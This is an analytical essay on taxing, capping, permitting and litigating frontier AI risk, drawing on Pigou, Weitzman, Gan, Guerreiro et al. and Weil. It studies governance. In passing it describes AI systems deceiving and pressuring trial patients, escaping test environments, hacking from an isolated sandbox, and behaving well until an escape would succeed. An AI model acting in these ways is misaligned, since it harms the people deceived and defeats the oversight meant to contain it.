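Finishing a month sooner is worth 2.75% of a racing lab's stake (the value it expects to have if there is no catastrophe), mostly because it improves the lab's odds of winning the prize. At the common-rule pace, the month saved adds 0.25% to the hazard if all three labs speed up. One lab speeding up alone adds a third of that, 0.083%, and this is the only cost it takes into account. The charge has to cover the difference between 2.75% and 0.083%, which is 2.67%. In general,

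charge per month = (N − 1)/N × (r + κπ)

where, as in the racing hurdle, N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ the effect of a head start and π the prize's share. For a lab with a stake of $1 trillion, the charge comes to about $27 billion for each month.

Only $1.7 billion of this charge covers the danger to the other two labs. The remaining $25 billion cancels the gain from taking the prize from them. Pigou saw no need to charge an electric company for ruining a gas works, since buyers gained what the old producers lost. Gan's model includes no customers, so winning the prize from a rival benefits nobody else. If competing to be first also brought people better products sooner, the right charge would be smaller.

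As with the factory's smoke, a government would get the wrong figure if it measured the harm at the present speed. When the labs race at full speed and one lab saves a month, each of its two rivals loses about 2.8% of its stake. If each stake is $1 trillion, the two rivals together lose about $55 billion. A charge that high would exceed what a lab gains from saving a month, so the labs would have a reason to go even slower than the common rule.

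The $27 billion charge also depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. With Gan's refitted numbers, the charge is about $5 billion if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The number of labs matters much less. With the prize still worth three times each lab's business, the original rate is 2.4% for two labs and 2.6% for four.

This first-order condition shows only that a lab would not gain from a small change of speed. A lab might still do better to give up the contest and wait if it kept saving $27 billion for every month it arrived after the common-rule date. To prevent this, the government would have to stop reducing the charge at that date.

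The charge also excludes the public's losses. At the common-rule pace, a month saved by one lab still adds about 6 million expected deaths. Even at the income-adjusted value of $1.7 million per life, that is a loss of roughly $11 trillion, about 400 times the charge. No lab could pay this, so a tax that included everyone's losses would force the labs to go even slower or find a much safer method.

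Converting the charge into a tax on research computing is difficult. In Gan's example, cutting research from 50% to 25% of a lab's computing delays arrival by only about four months, while cutting it from 0.33% to 0.06% delays arrival by 14 months. A flat tax on research computing that was right for the first cut would therefore be far too low for the second.

### Making a blunt tax fit the risk

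The tax on frontier training would also have to be very large. Suppose the example run uses $5 billion of computing and the firm expects to gain $10 billion after paying for it. A 10% tax would cost the firm $500 million, and it would still go ahead, as it would at any rate below 200%. A rate that reflected the full cost to Americans would be 6,800%. Applied to all computing, such rates would shut down much harmless activity, including earthquake modeling and hospital record-keeping.

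A government could instead tax only training that goes beyond the level existing models have reached, at a steeply rising rate. This would also be fairer to followers. If nine-tenths of the example run's danger comes from being first, the leader should pay $340 billion for the risk to Americans and a follower that repeats the run should pay $34 billion. Labs would have less reason to hurry, because the second to reach a level would pay much less. They would also have a reason to hide their progress, so inspectors would need to see unreleased models.

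A rising tax rate still requires a measure of how far each training run goes. Faivre and Cen think limits based on computing or model size are brittle because firms can restructure their work to stay just below them. Firms gain less from doing this when the rate rises gradually than when it jumps, but a gradual rise doesn't help if computing has become a poor guide to capability.

A tax credit would spare safety research from the tax, as long as officials could recognise it. Gan notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder than measuring computing, and that genuine safety research can also advance capability. A lab could then collect the credit for work that speeds up capability. Officials could guard against this by giving credits only for work that outside researchers can inspect.

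The credit should probably be worth most early on, because what researchers learn then protects every later model. In Gan's example of a single lab, shifting computing from customers to safety research, with more of it spent early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers give up about two months' worth of their usual services. Racing labs would speed up in response and lose part of this benefit, so a credit works better with a charge on speed.

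The tax can deter even the largest firms, though people worry that they could simply absorb it. A firm worth $1 trillion might be able to find $27 billion, but it would not pay that much to save a month that is worth less. Wealth matters more for new entrants, because a small firm with an equally good project may be unable to raise the money, which would leave the market to the companies already in it.

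The bigger danger from large firms is their political influence. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates. Each credit or exemption that makes a tax more accurate also makes it more complicated and gives companies another opportunity to lobby for favours.

### Proposals in the United States

In their paper, Faivre and Cen list the AI taxes that several American politicians had proposed by July 2026. They thank the office of one of these politicians, Senator Elizabeth Warren, for its comments.

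| Proposal | What it would charge | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | A one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock | Start a public investment fund |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms | Support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair |
| Senator Warren's call for an AI tax | No single base described, but attention to data centres' energy use | Address the costs of data centres |
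| Virginia's data-centre tax, which state lawmakers approved | Electricity that data centres use | Tax data centres' electricity use |

As described, none of them prices catastrophic risk. Virginia's comes closest, by accident, because training a frontier model uses a lot of electricity, but it charges a lab the same for training a dangerous model as for answering customers' questions with an old one. Ohio and Utah have limited their incentives for data centres or attached conditions to them, which also raises the cost of computing, whatever it is used for.

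Sanders's tax could take a large sum from frontier developers, but because it is charged only once, a firm would not owe more if its next training run were more dangerous. The tax would affect that run only if the public fund used its shares to influence the company. Collecting a corrective tax in stock might still be useful, because few firms could pay $27 billion in cash for every month they saved.

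The US Congress might find it easier to tax frontier AI training than to regulate it, even where regulation would suit the danger better. The Senate can pass major tax laws with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed.

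## Caps, permits and approval instead of a tax

A limit of 80 tonnes a week would cut the factory's output as much as the $20 tax did. If officials know the costs and the harm exactly, they can use either, because the same calculation gives the right tax and the right quantity. The choice matters when they are wrong about costs. Martin Weitzman worked out which does better in that case in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

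### When a limit beats a tax

Suppose each tonne costs the factory $10 more or $10 less to make than officials expected when they set the tax or the limit.

| Cost of each tonne | Best output | Output under the $20 tax | Output under the 80-tonne limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 more than expected | 72 tonnes | 70 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| $10 less than expected | 88 tonnes | 90 tonnes | 80 tonnes |

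In both cases the tax wastes $2.50 a week and the limit wastes $40. The tax does better because the owner can see his costs, and it leaves him free to respond to them. In general,

advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (c − d) / 2c²

Here c is how quickly the cost of cutting one more unit rises as the polluter cuts back, d is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises with output, and σ² is the variance of the officials' error about costs. For the factory, c is 1, d is 0.25 and σ² is 100, so the tax is better by $37.50 a week.

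The result reverses when harm rises steeply. Suppose officials want a lab to reduce its training, but their estimate of what each unit of computing is worth to the lab is either $1 billion too high or $1 billion too low. If c is 1, d is 4 and σ² is 1, the formula gives −1.5, so a limit is better by $1.5 billion. When a unit is worth $1 billion more than officials expected, the lab uses one extra unit under the tax, but the best increase is a fifth of a unit. The limit allows no increase, which is much closer to the best amount.

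Wrongly choosing a tax can lose much more than wrongly choosing a cap. With the two slopes swapped, so that c is 4 and d is 1, the tax is better by only about $0.09 billion. Weitzman noticed this pattern and thought cautious planners would often choose quantities to avoid very bad mistakes. His example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide the flights might not get the cheapest planes, but offering a price and hoping for the right number could be disastrous.

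Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, because it makes a tax and a limit equally likely to be wrong. The exception is when harm changes with costs. If the factory's smoke became $10 a tonne more harmful whenever a tonne became $10 cheaper to make, the best output would stay at 80 tonnes, and the limit would beat the tax by $62.50 a week. This exception may apply to frontier AI, because a research breakthrough that makes another unit of computing more valuable to a lab could also make that unit more dangerous. A tax would then allow more training just when training had become more dangerous.

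Weitzman also found that taxes gain an advantage when many polluters have unrelated costs, because those who can cut back cheaply then make most of the cuts. Only a few labs develop frontier AI, and they use similar methods. If their costs rise and fall together, most of this advantage disappears.

### Where is the dangerous level?

The case for a limit on AI therefore depends on whether harm rises steeply near some level of capability. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that it does for misalignment and catastrophic misuse, which either cause a catastrophe or do not. He would use taxes for unemployment and other social harms that grow more smoothly.

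But even if catastrophe would be sudden, the expected harm from each additional point of capability does not necessarily rise steeply, because nobody knows where the dangerous level is. Suppose extinction becomes certain once a model passes some level of capability, and officials think this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Each point below 100 then adds no expected harm, while each point between 100 and 200 adds a 1% chance of extinction, which costs Americans $34 trillion. The expected harm from another point jumps at 100, the lowest level officials can't rule out, wherever the true danger starts.

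A limit at 100 suits this case well. If officials think the danger could start anywhere from 50 to 250, expected harm jumps at 50 instead, so greater ignorance calls for a stricter limit. If they think there is some danger at every level and that it grows gradually, expected harm has no jump, and Weitzman's argument gives much less support to a limit.

Officials would also have to keep lowering any limit on computing just to hold capability at the same level, because training methods keep improving.

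### When the developer is more optimistic than the public

The regulator may also disagree with the developer about the harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society and whose beliefs the regulator cannot observe. The developer can sell an AI system in two periods, and a limited release in the first period may reveal how harmful the system is.

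Suppose 1,000 households would each pay $100 to use the system, and society expects each user to impose 20 cents of harm on every household. Each user would then cause $200 of expected harm for a use worth $100, so the system should stay off the market unless a test lowers this estimate. The developer expects each user to impose only 5 cents of harm on every household. Without regulation, it compares the 5 cents of harm it expects to bear itself with $100 of revenue from each user, and releases the system to everyone.

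A charge on realised damage does not stop the developer from releasing the system, because the developer expects less damage than society does. It expects to pay 5 cents for each of 1,000 households, or $50 per user, and still expects to make money. If it shared society's belief, it would expect to pay $200 per user and would hold the system back.

A charge in advance, based on society's estimate, removes this problem for the final release, because the developer owes $200 per user whatever it believes. But the charge can still lead to too much testing. Suppose the harm is either 2 cents or 38 cents, society thinks the two are equally likely, and a successful test would show which is right. The developer's average estimate is 5 cents, so it must think there is an 11 in 12 chance of the lower figure. It therefore expects a test to lead to a profitable release almost twice as often as society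 does, and will pay more to run one. If a test four times as large is twice as likely to give an answer, the developer tests the system on more than three times as many people as it should.

A regulator who knew the developer's beliefs could correct this with a higher tax on testing. But if the tax depended on what developers said they believed, they would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate would be right only on average, so some developers would test too much and others too little.

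Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. If society already expects the benefits to exceed the harm, the regulator approves the system immediately. If not, it caps the number of people in a test, and the optimistic developer tests on the full number allowed. After the test, the regulator approves the system if the harm is 2 cents and makes the developer withdraw it if the harm is 38 cents. The regulator never needs to know what the developer believes, and in the model the outcome is the best possible one, even when the developer cannot pay more than its sales revenue. A tax could achieve the same result only if it were designed to reproduce the rule, for example by taking all the revenue of any developer that tests on the wrong number of people.

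The rule works because the model assumes that no developer is more pessimistic than society. If one were, a maximum could not make it test more. Like a tax paid in advance, the rule also depends on how accurately the regulator estimates the harm.

### When nobody can undo the release

The two-stage rule also depends on the first release being reversible. In the model, a system withdrawn after the test does no harm in the second period. This assumption is reasonable for the examples that Guerreiro and colleagues give, because a bank can stop offering a bad loan and a city can take self-driving cars off its streets. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new financial products on small groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other financial regulators now do something similar.

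A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies others have made. Thieves may also copy a model during a small trial. A test that causes human extinction would also prevent the second stage from taking place.

In the model, harm also grows with the number of users, so a test on 1% of households does about 1% of the damage per period that a full release would. Testing the AI system from the example run on ten people would not limit the danger to those ten. Some of the danger would also come earlier, during training. Suppose half of the run's 1-in-10,000 risk arises in training and half in later use. A regulator who first examines the finished system can prevent at most the risk from use, a reduction worth $170 billion to Americans, because the firm has already exposed them to the risk from training.

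For irreversible harm, approval therefore has to come before training, based on evidence from something less dangerous than the model itself, such as a smaller model or a test in isolation. Neither is fully reliable. A smaller model may lack the abilities that make the larger one dangerous, and the system that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate.

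### Limits on computing

The simplest quantity rule limits the number of calculations a lab may use to train one model. But felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of the computing labs use for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, including those that find better training methods, so a lab could obey the limit and still improve its models through research.

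He would therefore combine three measures: a hard cap on each lab's total research computing, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs in case labs evade the other two. The cap would deal with sudden dangers and the tax with gradual ones. He would keep the limits adjustable so that labs could keep advancing slowly. He admits that a cap set too low could ruin the industry, whereas a tax makes the cost to companies easier to predict. But the tax restrains labs less as computing becomes more valuable to them.

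A regulator could instead limit the share of a lab's computing that goes to capability research. In Gan's model of a single lab, halving that share slows research by only about 29%, and because the lab's total computing doubles every six months, even a fixed share allows more and more research.

### Tradable permits

A permit system limits the total amount of an activity across an industry and lets companies trade their shares. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) explains how this could work for AI. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the computing available for them over a set period, and issue permits for that amount. Independent evaluators would give safer developers a lower risk multiplier, so they would pay less. With a multiplier of 0.5, for example, a run that uses 100 units of computing would need only 50 permits.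 Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

Christoph draws on the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first, and the price collapsed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. He concedes that computing is not itself a harm, and that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run.

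Trading permits can also make a dangerous training run possible. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a trade between two power stations leaves the total harm unchanged. But a single training run could do all of the harm in an AI catastrophe. Suppose five labs each receive permits for 20 units of computing, and a run becomes dangerous at 50 units. No lab can reach that level with its own permits, but a lab that buys the permits of two others can train with 60 units, even though the industry still uses no more than 100. The buyer will often be the leading lab, since it may gain most from a larger run.

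*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's comparison, supports this concern. It finds that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if permits trade at rates that reflect the expected difference in harm. A regulator could keep the trading and add a maximum size for any single run, but the maximum would then provide most of the safety. The regulator would also need a maximum if labs could save permits from year to year, as some carbon markets allow, because a lab could save up for one very large run.

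The market price of a permit would also be a poor measure of the danger. It would reflect what another unit of computing is worth to the labs, whereas the $340 billion charge on the example run was based on the expected harm to Americans. Christoph's multiplier accounts for the danger, but only if evaluators can measure it.

The most detailed proposal for AI permits has a different aim. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help smaller companies and academics compete. Their cap covers the computing that companies use to serve customers. It leaves training alone, because they fear that a cap on all computing would damage research. Each company would receive free allowances according to

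allowances = output × efficiency benchmark × adjustment for that company

A company that uses less power per calculation than the benchmark would have permits left over to sell. In a simple version of the model, a company with a computing cost of 1 uses 1 unit of computing when there is no permit market, and half a unit when the permit price is 3. As Coase's argument would predict, the number of free permits a company receives does not affect how much computing it uses, only whether it buys or sells permits.

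The proposal might well save electricity, but it would do little to reduce extinction risk and could increase it. Like a token tax, it could lead labs to move chips from serving customers to training, which it would not cap. If Gan's model of racing labs is right, the additional competitors the proposal aims to bring in could also make the race more dangerous.

### Ceilings on the hazard

A regulator could instead limit the risk directly. The AI Futures Project has proposed a maximum existential risk for each frontier company, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares this proposal with five other ways to control a lab's pace.

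| Rule | What the lab must do | What an inspector must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Computing floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and safety research, such as 70% and 25% | How the lab classifies its computing, and its published safety research |
| Pause for customers | Stop all research and use every chip to serve customers | That no computing trains or improves models |
| Pause for safety | Move computing from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety work is real |
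| Lag on research models | Do research only with older models, such as those from nine months earlier | Which model the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move computing from customers to safety research | How the lab classifies its computing, and its published safety research |
| Hazard ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly hazard would exceed the limit | The hazard itself |

The first five rules control how a lab uses its computing. They fix when the lab reaches each level of capability, but the remaining danger depends on how well safety research works. A ceiling fixes the maximum danger but leaves the delay uncertain. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the ceiling delays the lab by 25 months instead of 12. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay is 52 months.

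A government may want to promise both that the hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. A year is roughly how long a foreign rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan asks when both promises can hold, using the same scenario as in the model of racing labs, with an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

By the end of takeoff, a model with no safety work behind it would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so safety researchers must halve the hazard nearly six times. Even if they use all of the lab's computing, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the time limit.

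Gan also describes a plan that would keep them. For the first year, the lab stops capability research and uses all its computing for safety. By then its computing has quadrupled, so it can match its original rate of progress with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety research. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan cannot say whether any plan would work. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers receive no service for 30 months. They lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because most of that value comes after takeoff. If the regulator is sure that productivity is at least as high as assumed, another version of the plan reduces this loss to 4.1%.

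The promises therefore depend on how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. If it achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger. In Gan's scenario, the computing floors would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points.

Gan and felipecalerof disagree about short pauses. Chips and methods accumulate during a pause, so progress is faster afterwards. felipecalerof thinks this can cancel the benefit, because what matters is having more time to prepare when dangerous capabilities are close. In Gan's model, an early pause can help even if researchers learn nothing from it, because the lab then moves faster through the stages at which its AI systems are most dangerous. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but one that begins after about month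 13 raises it. These results assume that moving twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger from new training. If haste causes extra mistakes, felipecalerof's worry becomes more serious.

The ceilings are also very loose compared with what people would pay to avoid extinction. In Gan's scenario, the three companies are allowed to create a combined hazard of up to 4.9% a month. If they stayed at that limit for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, although in practice the hazard is much lower for most of the period. A limit of 1% a month for each company would allow the example run, since its entire risk is a hundredth of one month's allowance. Yet the run would be worth its cost to Americans only if its risk were below 1 in 340,000. A 1% ceiling makes sense as an improvement on a 75% chance of disaster, but it does not make the firm account for the harm it may do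 to others.

### Laws already in force

Existing laws mostly regulate what developers do. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. An Illinois law relies on outside audits of developers' conduct. Neither the EU rules nor the Illinois law puts a price on the risk that remains after a developer complies.

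A good practical reason to regulate conduct is that it can be easier to check than harm or risk. Weitzman gave the example of an open-pit mine, where inspectors can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but can easily check whether the owner has installed equipment to prevent it. Similarly, an auditor can check whether a lab ran its safety tests much more easily than she can estimate the lab's chance of causing extinction.

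Under this approach, a developer has no financial reason to do more than the rules require. If the firm planning the example run met every duty and a 1-in-10,000 risk remained, it would owe nothing for the $340 billion expected cost to Americans. Guerreiro and colleagues add that banning only the most dangerous systems is not enough, because developers would still test and release moderately risky ones too widely. The EU's power to withdraw a model resembles the second stage of their rule, but the EU does not require approval before a developer trains or releases a general-purpose model. The Commission can therefore act against harms that build up after release, but a catastrophe during training could happen before there was a model to withdraw.

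## Liability for harm

Someone injured by an AI system can sue the developer for damages, and a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the injury. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost outsiders $10 billion. A developer that would have to pay for all of it should be willing to spend up to $100 million to remove the danger. Regulators don't have to forecast the risk, because the developer does that and the court measures the harm only after it occurs.

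Gabriel Weil, a law professor, prefers liability to a tax. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that a tax suits carbon dioxide because officials can measure emissions in tonnes, while nobody can trace a flood to a particular car. He thinks the reverse is true of AI, because two models of the same size may differ greatly in danger, but a victim can usually find out whose model hurt them.

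### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous. The examples in Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Strict liability and negligence can lead to the same precautions. If a $20 million safety test would prevent $50 million of expected harm, a strictly liable firm runs the test to save money. A firm under a negligence rule also runs it if a court would consider it careless not to.

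The rules affect the amount of activity differently. Suppose the factory next to the laundry already has the best smoke filter available, and the remaining smoke does the damage described earlier. A court that looked only at the filter would find the owner careful, so he would pay nothing and make 100 tonnes a week. Under strict liability, he would pay for the harm from each tonne and stop at 80.

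Weil thinks negligence law has the same weakness with AI as it has with driving. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether his trip was worth the risk or whether he could have taken a smaller car. Weil therefore doubts that a court would hold a developer negligent just for building a model that nobody knew how to make safe.

Ramakrishnan (2026) disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. (Tort law lets people claim for most wrongs other than broken contracts.) He cites an English judge who said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. American courts have likewise held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that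 its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

He is probably right that a jury would have little sympathy for that defence. But a court judging the release itself would have to weigh all the model's benefits against all its risks, a calculation that strict liability leaves to the developer.

Negligence can also be hard to prove, because the evidence and most of the expertise are inside the lab. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness whenever a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer could still argue that it had been careful.

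The best argument for a negligence rule is that strict liability can stop useful products. Suppose a careful release would still cause $3 billion of expected harm and would earn the developer $2 billion. A strictly liable developer would cancel it. Cancelling is right if outsiders would have gained only $500 million, but it costs society a net $4 billion if they would have gained $5 billion. Large outside gains like this could be common, since innovators seem to keep only a small share of the value they create.

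In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that governments should reward those benefits directly, with grants, prizes or tax credits, instead of letting firms impose risks without paying for them. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will soon enact a subsidy precise enough to do this. Until one does, strict liability for every AI accident would probably discourage some worthwhile products.

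### Damages larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could owe. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a firm has no financial reason to care about the part of the harm that exceeds its assets.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the cost of each regime plus either the expected harm or the damages the developer would expect to pay.

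| Safety regime | Price of the regime | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost if courts require the advanced regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
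| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but a strictly liable firm chooses the basic one. The firm can lose at most $5 billion, so it would not spend another $40 million to halve the risk again. Under a negligence rule, the firm chooses the advanced regime if courts require it, because complying frees the firm from all liability.

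By Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence liability gives a firm a significant reason to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, though he concludes that it does so for both. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, a firm that cared only about money would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy, because it would not spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. Even the advanced regime is worth its cost only if the firm expects courts to excuse it from liability more than 60% of the time.

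Large debts can also lead a firm to take more reckless risks, which Ramakrishnan calls a gamble for resurrection. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion already owes $1.5 trillion for one accident, and the case will take years to reach judgment. Its shareholders have nothing left to lose, so a project with a 10% chance of earning another $1 trillion would be worth trying for them, even if failure meant a second disaster.

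In the limiting case, extinction, damages for American deaths alone would be $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million a life, or 3,400 times the value of the firm planning the example run. But no plaintiff, court or defendant would remain, so the shareholders' expected loss is $100 million, the same as it would be without liability law.

### Weil's punitive damages

Nobody can collect damages after such a disaster, so Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes strict liability for dangerous AI systems, combined with punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's own loss. The punitive damages would cover the uninsurable risk the developer had run, which is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

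His main example is an AI system that has to recruit patients for the trial of a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives and pressures others into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster is $2 billion, so each of the 100 patients receives $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 for the harm she suffered.

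The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

one victim's punitive damages = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable disasters. CP is the victim's loss and CT is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to compensate, so CP / CT is the victim's share. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's accident is related to the larger danger. EP is the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions reduce her kind of accident by 1%, and EA is the average of that percentage over all compensable accidents.

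If precautions that halve the risk of an accident also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of disaster by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose the example run could lead to two kinds of accident, each with a 10% chance and each costing $1 billion. In one, the model gives patients wrong doses of medicine, and EP is 0.2. In the other, it escapes from a test and damages other companies' computers, and EP is 1. With N at $340 billion, punitive damages would be about $570 billion for the wrong doses and $2.8 trillion for the escape. The developer would therefore have five times as much reason to prevent the escape, which is more closely related to the risk of extinction.

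Weil is inconsistent about CT. He defines it as the expected loss, but he also suggests that a jury could add up the harm the system actually did, as in the drug trial. If that accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer expected to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, so a court has to divide the damages by the chance of the accident.

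### What the example run would owe

Suppose the example run has a 10% chance of causing a single kind of compensable accident. The expected loss to Americans from extinction is $340 billion, so the punitive damages after an accident have to be ten times that, or $3.4 trillion. The firm is worth $1 trillion. In general,

punitive damages = added risk of extinction × $3.4 quadrillion / chance of a compensable accident

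With a 10% chance of an accident, the firm can pay in full only if the added risk of extinction is below about 1 in 34,000. The limit is much lower when accidents are rare. These figures leave out ordinary damages for the accident itself.

| Chance of a compensable accident | Punitive damages for the example run | Highest extinction risk the firm could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $680 billion | 1 in 6,800 |
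| 10% | $3.4 trillion | 1 in 34,000 |
| 1% | $34 trillion | 1 in 340,000 |

Weil's proposal could still stop the run, because a 10% chance of losing the whole firm costs shareholders $100 billion in expectation, and they hope to gain only $10 billion. If the chance of an accident stayed at 10%, the firm would go ahead only if it reduced the extinction risk below 1 in 340,000, which is also the threshold under the tax.

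But the firm could also cut the chance of an accident below about 1%. Its shareholders would then expect to lose less than $10 billion and would approve the run, even though the extinction risk would still be 1 in 10,000.

### Preventing the warning but not the disaster

Weil recognises that firms might prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger risk. His formula guards against this as long as firms can pay the damages. Halving the chance of an accident doubles the punitive damages, so the firm's expected payment stays the same unless it eliminates such accidents entirely. The safeguard fails when the damages already exceed what the firm can pay, because its payment cannot rise as accidents become less likely. In the example run, cutting the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% would save shareholders an expected $50 billion and might not reduce the risk of extinction.

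A developer can also avoid looking for dangers, or keep quiet about those it finds. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious fault in any system of liability for AI, because governments and outside researchers rely on the labs to discover and explain new dangers. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to discover and disclose an accident or to hire independent evaluators. He also suggests that directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if they had hired no such evaluators. He doubts these changes would be enough.

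Some catastrophes might come without a warning accident. A capable system might behave well until an attempt to escape human control was sure to succeed. Weil replies that the plan doesn't need any accidents, because the expectation of having to pay makes developers careful. He accepts that the plan fails if developers can be confident that no warning accident will come before a catastrophe, and that other policies would then be necessary.

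### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Under Weil's plan, a jury would decide how large a reasonable person with the developer's information would have thought the risk was when the system was trained or released. It could not use the present risk, because the developer would normally have withdrawn the system after the accident. Expert witnesses would describe the ways the system might have caused a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that, if capable, it would have done it. Adding up the expected harm from each gives a minimum for N, since the experts may have missed some.

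Critics doubt that courts can make this estimate. Weil answers that a regulator deciding how strict to be has to make the same estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has at least seen how the system failed. He also thinks juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

When firms can go bankrupt, jury awards that are correct on average can still deter too little. Suppose the correct award is $1 trillion, which is the most the firm can pay, but juries are equally likely to award $200 billion or $1.8 trillion. The firm pays $200 billion in the first case and only $1 trillion in the second, so it expects to pay $600 billion. Deterrence weakens further as juries disagree more about such large risks.

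The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical method called "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself extremely fast. As Weil and his interviewer describe it, Hanson would start with a list of warning signs and multiply the damages once for each sign the accident matched. If each match tripled the damages, two matches would multiply them by 9 and five by 243. Hanson wanted to leave judges and juries less discretion. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and that the list treats them as equally important. A fixed list would make awards easier to predict, but a firm could owe the same amount for two systems that carried very different risks.

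### A leading role or a supporting one?

Weil was replying to a 2024 article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments created proper regulation. Weil believes tort law should be the main way to govern AI risk. Regulators can require safety methods that already exist, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A strictly liable firm has a reason to look for better methods, or to wait until somebody finds them.

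Weil admits that liability has gaps. It works poorly across borders and would work poorly against a lab that a government had taken over. It also does not cover the harm a developer does by making its rivals hurry. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI then took more risks to stay ahead and caused an accident, no court would hold Meta responsible. In models of races between labs, that kind of harm could account for a large part of the danger.

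Ramakrishnan has become more doubtful about relying on the courts. In September 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that governments should build on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature. In his 2026 article he says that highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging, and he calls for independent experts with the legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

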